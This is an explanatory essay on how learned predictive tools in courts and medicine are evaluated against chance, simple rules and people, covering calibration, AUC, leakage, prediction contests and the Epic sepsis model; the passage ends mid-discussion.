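# How accurate learned predictive tools are compared with people and chance, and why their errors can be strange

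## What a predictive tool does and how its errors are counted

A predictive tool turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction or a recommendation. Courts in the United States use such tools to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, doctors use them to estimate whether a tumour is malignant, and driverless cars use them many times a second to make predictions about the road ahead. A tool is *learned* if its developers fitted its rule to past data instead of writing the rule themselves. Many learned tools have good average scores, but a good average score may not make a tool safe to rely on, because an average does not distinguish between kinds of error, and learned tools make some errors that hardly any person would make.

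### From past cases to a decision

Developers of a learned tool usually start with a file of past cases. For each case, the file contains some recorded facts, X (such as age, charges and earlier convictions, or the pixels of a scan), and an outcome, Y, which is 1 if the event of interest happened and 0 if it did not. The developers then fit the tool by searching for a function f whose output f(X) is close to Y across the file. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe fitting as trying many versions of f and keeping the one with the smallest prediction error.

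A flexible enough function can also fit chance patterns in its data, which statisticians call overfitting. On new patients, an overfitted tool ranks people less well than it did on the old ones, and its probabilities are too extreme (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). A tool should therefore be tested on cases that were not used to fit it, preferably from other hospitals or later years. The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it to 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019.

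Tools differ in how much of f people choose by hand. In a hand-built points table, experts decide which facts matter and how many points each one earns, and a clerk can add them up. A fitted regression is similarly simple (it multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability), but its weights come from the data. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, combines features of both. It adds up points for nine factors, such as age at arrest and earlier failures to appear. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the official description of the tool, the points reflect how strongly each factor is linked to the outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights seem to be regression weights rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

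A neural network passes its input through many layers of weighted sums, which lets it work on raw material such as an X-ray image. It has far too many weights for anyone to work out its rule by reading them. Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text, and it needs no past cases from the particular task. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) described each case in words, added a multiple-choice question about the outcome, and used the probability the model gave to the answer as its risk score.

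However it works, a predictive tool produces a number, and someone has to set a threshold to turn that number into a decision. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend a threshold of 10%. Patients whose probability of malignancy is at or above 10% have advanced surgery, and the rest have a more conservative operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that anyone who uses this threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needed, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Data could not settle which was right, because the clinicians were disagreeing about how to weigh the harms. Courts take the same step with a local policy table that matches PSA scores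 to conditions of release, though the judge may depart from it.

### Counting the errors

Here are ten invented women with an ovarian tumour, the probability of malignancy an invented tool gave each, and what surgery later showed. The threshold is 50%.

| Woman | Tool's probability | Tumour | Result at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | malignant | true positive |
| B | 80% | malignant | true positive |
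| C | 70% | benign | false positive |
| D | 55% | malignant | true positive |
| E | 35% | benign | true negative |
| F | 30% | benign | true negative |
| G | 20% | malignant | false negative |
| H | 12% | benign | true negative |
| I | 5% | benign | true negative |
| J | 3% | benign | true negative |

A positive is a case that the tool flags. It is a true positive if the event is present (here, a malignant tumour) and a false positive if it is not. A false negative is a case with the event that the tool does not flag, like woman G, and a true negative is a case without the event that the tool does not flag. The base rate is the share of all cases with the event, here 4 in 10. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the event that the tool flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of cases without the event that the tool does not flag, here 5 of 6, or 83%.

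Accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool gets right, is 8 in 10. Most people ask for this figure, but it can mislead badly. When the event is rare, a tool that never flags anybody has excellent accuracy. Accuracy also gives both kinds of error the same weight. Lowering the threshold in the table from 50% to 10% makes the tool flag eight women instead of four. It then catches all four cancers, but four women have unnecessary advanced surgery, and accuracy drops from 80% to 60%. By the doctors' own weighting, in which a missed cancer counts nine and an unnecessary operation counts one, the 10% threshold is still better, because its total harm is four, compared with ten at the 50% threshold (one error of each kind).

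Because thresholds are a matter of choice, researchers like to have a measure that doesn't depend on one. They usually use the AUC, or "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the tool ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The tool orders 20 of them correctly, but wrongly ranks C above D, and C, E and F above G. The AUC is therefore 20/24, or 0.83. A coin would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. ADNEX scored 0.91 on its 894 women. Tools for pretrial decisions do much worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a systematic review of six such tools, which found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

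The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, as in an example from Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 paper, the AUC would stay at 0.91, but the probabilities would be too low to justify advanced surgery even for a woman who almost certainly has cancer. Checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would reveal this fault. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients given a probability of 10% have the event. The invented tool seems well calibrated, although ten cases are weak evidence. The four women above the 50% threshold have an average probability of 74%, and three had cancer; the other six average 17.5%, and one had it. One suggested minimum for a precise calibration curve is 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

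A predictive tool with a good AUC can still do harm if it is poorly calibrated. In a test on two million patients, two British models of ten-year heart risk had almost the same AUC, 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2-2011. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) use this example to argue that a tool with a lower AUC can be more useful.

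Language models show the same split. Across 31 data sets, Ren and colleagues found a median AUC of 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with some tasks above 0.9 and others no better than chance. Its probabilities were typically about 24 percentage points away from the observed frequencies, and in many data sets they were consistently too high or consistently too low. The models in that study are old, so its figures don't show how well current models perform. Its method still applies, as does its warning about how much accuracy varies between tasks. Only 19% of the variation in AUC was between data sets, and the rest was between tasks within the same data set, so success on one question in a field was weak evidence of success on another.

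### Three separate questions

None of these measures shows that anyone should use a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people tend to confuse when they debate courtroom tools: whether the tool predicts the outcome at all, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it.

In their notation, the tool's prediction is f(X), a function of the recorded facts alone. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for informative things that no database holds, such as an expression of remorse, and ε for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. A tool with real predictive power can still be less accurate than the judge if U is informative enough, and a mediocre tool can be more accurate if ε distorts the judge's predictions enough. A high AUC for f does not show whether the tool is better than the judge,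 because it contains no information about g.

A tool that predicts more accurately than unaided people may not help people decide better, because they have to know when to follow it. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen in 2019, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending more accurately than participants who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Their departures from the advice must, on balance, have made their predictions less accurate. In another experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

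The PSA is a good test case because researchers have studied all three questions about it: whether it predicts outcomes, whether it beats judges, and whether it improves their decisions. It was among the six tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, so it does predict. It did not beat the judges in a 2025 analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, where its recommendations produced more errors overall about who would reoffend, and more false positives, than the judges produced on their own. The first randomised field trial of such a tool, with 1,891 cases, found no significant difference in false-positive or false-negative rates between judges who saw the PSA and judges who did not. The judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but that figure probably overstates its influence, since judges would often have made the same decision without it. One trial of one tool cannot rule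 out benefits elsewhere, but the PSA shows that a tool can predict outcomes without beating judges or measurably improving their decisions.

A tool that is worse than people on average might still help them, as long as it makes mistakes on different cases. Whether it helps depends on which cases those are.

### Strange errors

In 2020 a team from Google Health found that an AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that the system also missed several cancers that all six had found, and that the team could not easily explain why. AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI* reprints the scan of one of these missed cancers, a dense mass in the lower inner part of the right breast. It also shows a small irregular mass that the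 system found and all six radiologists missed.

The dense mass is an example of a strange error, one that a competent person would rarely make on that case and that people therefore don't expect. Strange errors need not be frequent or serious. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their "weirdness". Human mistakes, they argue, cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance, which makes them easy to plan for. Hospitals, for instance, count the instruments after an operation. Language models, they say, make mistakes at seemingly random points and sound just as confident when they are wrong. The essay relies on examples rather than measurements, and Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some of the models' oddities have human counterparts.

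Whether an error is strange depends on what people actually do on the same case. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), researchers used AI to rewrite written medical cases as conversations or summaries. Clinicians who saw the new format changed their recommendations on self-care and the use of medical resources far more often than language models did. A model that changes its advice because of the format has made an error, perhaps a serious one, but this evidence suggests the error isn't strange, because clinicians make it too.

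An average score cannot reveal strange errors. In the table of ten women, the tool missed G's tumour. That miss would be strange if the tumour was so large and obvious that every surgeon would have seen it at a glance, but not if it was so faint that every surgeon would have taken it for benign. In either case the sensitivity is 75%, the AUC is 0.83 and the calibration is the same, because these measures use only the tool's output and the outcome. To identify strange errors, the table would also need a column for what a competent person would have concluded about each woman.

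Comparing a tool's average accuracy with a person's also reveals almost nothing about whether they make the same errors. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that if each is right 95% of the time, both must be right, and so agree, on at least 90% of cases, even if they never fail on the same one. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people and image-recognition models on distorted pictures. The models were typically more accurate than people on the easiest pictures. But across the conditions in which people still recognised something, no model's errors overlapped with people's nearly as much as people's errors overlapped with each other's.

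Breaking average accuracy down by group helps somewhat. Burnell and colleagues cite a system that was 90% accurate at classifying faces as male or female, but was wrong for 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Somebody had to suspect that skin type and sex mattered before choosing those groups, and with a strange error nobody yet knows which feature to suspect. Researchers then need the result for every case, so they can compare it with human answers on the same cases. Burnell and colleagues also cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full.

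## Measuring a tool against chance and simple rules

A tool's score means little without the score of a much simpler method on the same cases. The easiest baseline to beat is a coin flip, which is right about half the time whatever the base rate. Always giving the most common answer can be much harder to beat when the event is rare. For probability forecasts, giving every case the base rate can do slightly better. A short rule with two to four variables, such as age and number of earlier arrests, is usually harder still to beat, and a clerk can apply it by hand. There is little reason to buy a complicated tool that can't beat such a rule. People are also a baseline, though comparing a tool with them fairly takes more care.

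### A worked example

Suppose a court has 10,000 defendants, 5% of whom will miss their hearing, and a tool with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. The tool flags 350 of the 500 people who will miss the hearing and 1,900 of the 9,500 who will turn up. It is right about 7,950 people, which makes it 79.5% accurate, while simply predicting that everyone will turn up would be 95% accurate.

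The clerk's answer doesn't help anyone find the 500, though. Of the 2,250 people the tool flags, 15.6% will miss their hearing, about three times the base rate, compared with only 1.9% of those it doesn't flag. Sending reminders to everyone flagged would reach 350 of the 500, whereas sending the same number at random would reach about 113. The predictions are good enough for sending reminders, but very few people would think them good enough to justify jail, because jailing everyone flagged would mean jailing 1,900 people who would have turned up.

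Accuracy only scores yes-or-no answers. To score probabilities, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. If every defendant gets a probability of 5%, the squared difference is 0.95² for each of the 500 for whom the event happened and 0.05² for each of the 9,500 for whom it didn't, so the average is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If B0 is this base-rate score, the skill score of a tool with Brier score B is 1 − B/B0. A perfect tool scores 1, a tool no better than the base rate scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

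Suppose the tool gives everyone it flags a 15.6% probability of missing the hearing and everyone else a 1.9% probability, so that it is perfectly calibrated. For the accuracy figures in the table, a flag counts as a prediction that the person will miss the hearing.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone (a coin) | 50% | 0.25 | −4.26 |
| 0% for everyone ("never") | 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
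| 5% for everyone (the base rate) | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 15.6% if flagged, 1.9% if not (the tool) | 79.5% | 0.0443 | 0.07 |

The tool's flags triple the odds of finding someone who won't turn up, but its skill is only 0.07. Most of the people it flags will still turn up, so a flag removes very little of the uncertainty about any one of them. The score would be far worse if the tool were overconfident. If it gave the people it flags a 100% probability of not turning up and everyone else 0%, its Brier score would be 0.205 and its skill −3.3.

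This invented tool is about as good as real court tools. Because it has only two outputs, many pairs of defendants tie. Counting each tie as half right gives an AUC of 0.75, just above the 0.64 to 0.73 that Desmarais and colleagues found for pretrial tools in their 2021 review. For sentencing tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues that found AUCs from 0.42 (worse than chance) to 0.82. Among studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75.

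A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks seven pairs in ten correctly, but a judge wants to know how likely one particular person is to reoffend, which also depends on the base rate. If 30% of the invented defendants missed their hearings instead of 5%, the AUC would still be 0.75, but 60% of the people flagged would miss theirs, and the tool would be more accurate than always predicting that no one will miss a hearing (77% against 70%). A calibration check would show judges how often the predicted outcome occurs among people with a given score, but according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi very few validation studies of court tools report one.

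They also found mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods. They suggest this may be because court files contain only a few simple variables, such as age and criminal history, so a flexible method has few complicated patterns to find.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 a team led by Princeton sociologists ran a public contest to find out how well anyone could predict the lives of American teenagers. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the result. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and had visited homes to test the children and observe the neighbourhood. By the time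 the children were nine, the dataset had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

The contestants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit", whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had done job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families, used another eighth for a public leaderboard, and kept the remaining three-eighths hidden until the end. 160 teams made valid submissions, many of them using machine-learning methods.

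Salganik and colleagues scored each submission by comparing its squared errors on the hidden families with those from predicting the training average for everyone. They call the result R², but for yes-or-no outcomes such as eviction it is the Brier skill score, with the base rate in the training data as the baseline. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best of the 160 teams therefore had about as much skill at predicting evictions as the invented tool had at predicting missed hearings.

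The organisers also built a benchmark, a simple regression on four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, marital status and education. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The benchmark was only slightly worse than the best submissions, and it beat many of the others.

The teams used very different techniques but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, and combining submissions brought no substantial improvement. Nearly all the teams predicted the same families well and the same families badly. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were large where the event had happened and small where it had not, as expected from forecasts that stay close to a low base rate. Which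 team ranked first was also partly luck. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, note that when the organisers redrew the test families at random, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time.

### Unpredictable lives or thin data

*What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* (Garip, 2020), a commentary on the contest, gives two possible explanations for the failure. There might be a ceiling on how well anyone can predict life outcomes, or the data might be too limited for machine learning to perform at its best.

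Some of the organisers went back to the families to find out more. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) split a tool's expected squared error into two parts. *Irreducible error* is the average variance of the outcome among people whose recorded facts are identical. No method can remove it, because any tool must give identical records the same prediction. *Learning error*, which better methods or more cases can reduce, is the average squared gap between the tool's prediction and the true average for people with that record.

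The researchers then interviewed 40 families, deliberately including many whose child's grades the best model had predicted badly. Charles (the names are pseudonyms) attended an online school and normally worked upstairs, where his parents could supervise him. In the term whose grades the model was predicting, he worked in the basement and played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, and he got 1.75. Lola got 3.75 when the model had predicted 3.04, apparently because a neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt gave her chaotic home support that the survey had not measured. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant of the four available answers, but her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

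All three explanations are plausible, but an interviewer can find a plausible explanation for almost any miss once the outcome is known. The researchers partly guarded against this by not telling the lead interviewer the child's actual or predicted grades. Perhaps more tellingly, they did not find any short list of extra questions that would have improved the predictions much, and the missing facts were different in each family.

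Adding more cases to a dataset reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Irreducible error falls when more variables are added, but learning error can rise because the number of possible records grows very quickly. With 12,942 yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than there are atoms in the universe, and the teams had 2,121 families to learn from.

Freiesleben and Zezulka think this is too few for the contest to show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They add that the families were poorer than average and that adolescence is a volatile age. Other outcomes seem easier to predict. They cite a study of people in their forties in which predictions of hourly wages scored 0.53 on the same measure. They accept the weaker conclusion that predictions of individual lives from the data usually available will probably be better than chance but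 poor.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any of this error irreducible. They argue that some of it comes from facts that researchers have not yet measured or have measured badly, and that nobody can know how much error chance would still cause if researchers measured everything perfectly. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a given set of variables and agree that new variables could shrink it. A court or a welfare office can use only the variables in its files, so for its purposes the error is irreducible until someone adds more.

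If the data were too limited, complex methods should do much better with millions of cases. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested this in the Netherlands in *Births are difficult to predict*. In their contest, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained their models on a detailed survey with 987 known outcomes. Others trained theirs on official registers of income, education, housing and family ties for about four million people.

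The contest scored entries by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of actual parents that the model flagged and the share of flagged people who became parents. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to get, but the register model also had larger squared errors when both models predicted the same people. A transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on life histories and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57 on the registers. The best register model used an older method that combines many small decision trees, and its score barely improved after the first 100,000 training cases.

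How good the models in this contest look depends heavily on the baseline. A regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.19 on the registers and 0.25 on the survey, and the best models scored three times as high. But flagging everybody would also have beaten the regression, with scores of about 0.26 and 0.36. The regression did badly partly because it flagged only people whose predicted probability of having a child was above 50%, while the teams could tune their thresholds. A much better baseline used only whether and when people said they intended to have a child. It scored 0.64 on the survey, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it. The best register model was right about 87% of the time, while predicting that nobody would have a child was right 85% of the time.

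Sivak and colleagues also estimated a ceiling on how well births can be predicted. They simulated a population in which a model had all the relevant information except the luck of conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception. Its F1 was 0.86 to 0.94 on survey-like data and 0.88 to 0.96 on register-like data, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The true ceiling might be higher, because genes or health records might predict some of what they treated as luck. Including chance in jobs, illness and relationships, which they left out, would lower it. The actual models fell well short of the ceiling, so better information could improve them, but more cases of the same kind are unlikely to help much, at least for births.

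### How leakage inflates a score

Both contests hid the test outcomes from the contestants. Most researchers test their own tools, and they can easily let in information that the tool would not have in real use, which is called leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) documented it in 17 fields.

The simplest kind of leak occurs when test cases also appear in the training data. Suppose a tool is 70% accurate on new cases, but a fifth of the test cases were in its training data and it has memorised their outcomes. Its measured accuracy will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%, six points higher than its accuracy on new cases. The overlap can be less obvious than a duplicated record. In the Dutch contest, two partners usually have the same new child, so a model trained on one partner's outcome might link the two partners and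 use that outcome to predict the other's. The organisers therefore kept each household together when they split the data into training and test sets, and did the same for married couples who lived apart. Even so, they later identified a possible leak in the way the Dutch statistics office works out which unmarried people live together.

Contestants can also tailor their entries to a test by trying it repeatedly and keeping whatever scores well. The Dutch organisers allowed only five attempts on the survey data for this reason. Picking the best of 160 submissions by their scores on the hidden families also overstates the winner's accuracy, although Salganik and colleagues judged the effect to be small.

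Another kind of leak occurs when a recorded fact results from the outcome, or from somebody having already noticed it. For example, a drug order is a good clue that a patient has the disease the drug treats, but a tool that relies on the order may only be detecting that a doctor already suspects the disease.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The company reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

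Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. The AUC was 0.63, lower than Epic had claimed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis and its timing from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients.

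The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the timing of the test matters. Kamran and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 patients, as summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and lower for predictions made before the first sign of treatment, when a warning would be most useful.

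Results also varied a lot from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, covering 922,754 patients or stays in total, and found an average of 0.65. Scores don't always fall that much in outside tests. In the same analysis, Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions averaged 0.70, compared with the company's own figure of 0.73. Apart from leakage and definitions, a score can also drop because patients differ or because the tool learned a shortcut that works only in the hospitals it came from.

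Many published models are never tested on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of 75 studies of sepsis patients in intensive care, found that only 27 had tested their models this way. Only three had evidence from patients followed forward in time.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a more flexible method and can adjust to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and ran the old version silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the outside test broadly confirmed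 the company's claim. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

The high AUCs may partly reflect which patients were included. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The highest AUC came from MetroHealth in Cleveland, where half of all visits lasted about five hours or less. Many of those patients were probably not very ill, and it is easier to rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle than above another seriously ill person.

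Even the new version was less accurate in Michigan than a rule of never predicting sepsis. Of the visits that remained after the exclusions, 4.1% involved sepsis, so a doctor who never expected it would have been 96% accurate. The model was about 82% accurate with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 13% had sepsis, roughly three times the base rate, which is similar to the ratio for the invented court tool. At the other sites, 20% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

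Those figures count each visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would check between 24 and 69 alerts, depending on the site, for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts to reduce the load. They can't simply copy each other's thresholds, because the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia.

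## Comparing a tool with people on the same cases

Before a hospital or a court buys a learned tool, a nurse or a judge usually makes the prediction, so the comparison that matters most to the buyer is between the tool and people. Researchers can make it by giving both the same cases and counting how many each gets right. The result depends heavily on who the people are, what they see, whether they learn how their earlier predictions turned out, how the researchers establish the true answer, and how many cases there are.

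### Clinicians against formulas

Social scientists have made such comparisons for almost a century. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. For each one he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of earlier offences, were in the person's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

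Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 studies of this kind in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In a *clinical* prediction, a person weighs the facts in their head, while a *mechanical* prediction uses a formula, table or program that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Meehl found that the mechanical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one study, and that one later turned out to contain a statistical error.

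*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. The lecture notes *Clinstix* (Vrieze, 2016) give the usual tally of 63 studies favouring mechanical prediction, 65 ties and 8 favouring clinicians. (Grove and Meehl's earlier report on the same project gives 64, 64 and 8.) A method counted as better only if its advantage was about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct, so a study counted as a tie could still have found a modest advantage. Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues found mechanical prediction substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians substantially better in 6% to 16%, so the usual tally is close to the most favourable result for mechanical prediction.

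To keep the comparisons fair, the reviewers left out studies in which clinicians and the formula made predictions about different people, and comparisons in which clinicians could skip hard cases that the formula had to answer. No formula had more information than the clinicians, and in most studies it had less. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, for example, college counsellors predicted students' grades after reading several sets of test scores and a long questionnaire and then interviewing each student. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades roughly matched the counsellors for women and beat them for men. Interviews may even make clinicians' predictions less accurate, since clinicians in the 136 studies did worse relative to the formulas when their information included an interview.

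Robert Holt, a psychologist who argued with Meehl for decades, thought the contests were unfair for another reason. Researchers had often fitted the formula to the exact outcome being predicted, while the clinicians had never studied that outcome and had little idea what led to it. This can't fully explain why the formulas did well, because Burgess's count did well without fitted weights. But Grove and Meehl found that formulas with fitted weights did best, so some formulas probably benefited from past outcomes that the clinicians had never seen.

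The comparisons also cover only part of a clinician's work, because they begin after somebody has collected the facts. Vrieze summarises a study in which pathologists rated several features of biopsies from 193 people who died of Hodgkin's disease, then gave each biopsy an overall rating of severity. The overall rating was not associated with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the separate features was. The pathologists evidently saw features that mattered but combined them badly.

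### Why simple formulas do well

Unlike people, a formula always gives the same prediction from the same facts. Suppose a clinician's prediction is J = M + e, where M is a fixed weighting of the facts and e is a departure from it that is unrelated to the outcome. The correlation between J and the outcome is then the correlation between M and the outcome multiplied by the correlation between J and M. Because the correlation between J and M is below 1, the clinician must predict the outcome less well than their own rule does.

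The psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared judges with formulas on 861 personality-test profiles of psychiatric patients. Twenty-nine judges, some of them experts, tried to tell psychosis from neurosis. Goldberg then built a formula for each judge that imitated that judge's answers. On new profiles, the formulas were more accurate than the judges they imitated. A simpler rule, which added three of the test's scores and subtracted two, was more accurate than the best judge.

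Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, asked whether the weights mattered at all. He called a linear formula "improper" if its weights were not the best-fitting ones. In one of his examples, people predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each student. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas built to imitate those people's predictions reached 0.50. A formula that gave all ten facts equal weight reached 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 that a fitted regression reached on new students.

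Equal weights work because the useful facts in such problems tend to be positively correlated. If two facts on the same scale have a correlation of 0.5, a score that counts them equally has a correlation of 0.98 with a score that counts the first one double, so the two scores rank people in almost the same order. Fitted weights can therefore improve little on equal ones here, and they overfit when the sample is small. The important decisions, which people usually make, are which facts to include and whether each counts for or against.

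Vrieze adds that clinicians often never find out what happened to their patients, remember their successes better than their failures, and are too confident. Meehl himself pointed out an obvious weakness of formulas. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and you know that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. Vrieze says that clinicians who were free to override formulas still did worse than the formulas, presumably because they treated too many cases as exceptions.

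### Who the people are

Most of the people in Grove's review were professionals. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) used members of the public instead. They took 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, had scored these defendants for their risk of reoffending. People recruited online each read short descriptions of 50 of them that gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years.

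COMPAS was correct for 65.2% of the defendants. The typical participant was correct for 62.8%, a small but statistically significant difference. A majority vote of the participants who had seen each defendant was correct 67.0% of the time. So the tool was a little better than a typical lay person and no better than a group of them. With 1,000 defendants, each percentage is uncertain by about three points either way.

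Many readers rightly saw this result as an embarrassment for COMPAS, since courts pay for the tool, but it is weaker evidence that people predict crime well. Dressel and Farid also fitted a formula using only age and number of previous convictions, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS. All the methods may have been close to the limit of what a short criminal record can predict.

The participants were not judges either. Grove and Meehl found that training and experience made almost no difference to how clinicians compared with formulas, which suggests that judges might not have done much better on the same descriptions. But that is a guess until someone tests judges, and studies of judges' real decisions have their own difficulties.

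In medicine, researchers can usually recruit the relevant professionals, but physicians vary widely in experience. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares a diagnostic agent called MIRA with two separate groups. One had four board-certified doctors from a German university hospital. The other had six physicians, ranging from one who had just passed the licensing exam to specialists with more than a decade of experience. All ten worked under the same conditions as the agent. A single average for all of them would depend on how many beginners the researchers invited.

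### What they see and whether they get feedback

Dressel and Farid told their participants after every answer whether it was right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with people and algorithms doing about equally well. They then changed the conditions, and the algorithms did better than people on all three other datasets they tried.

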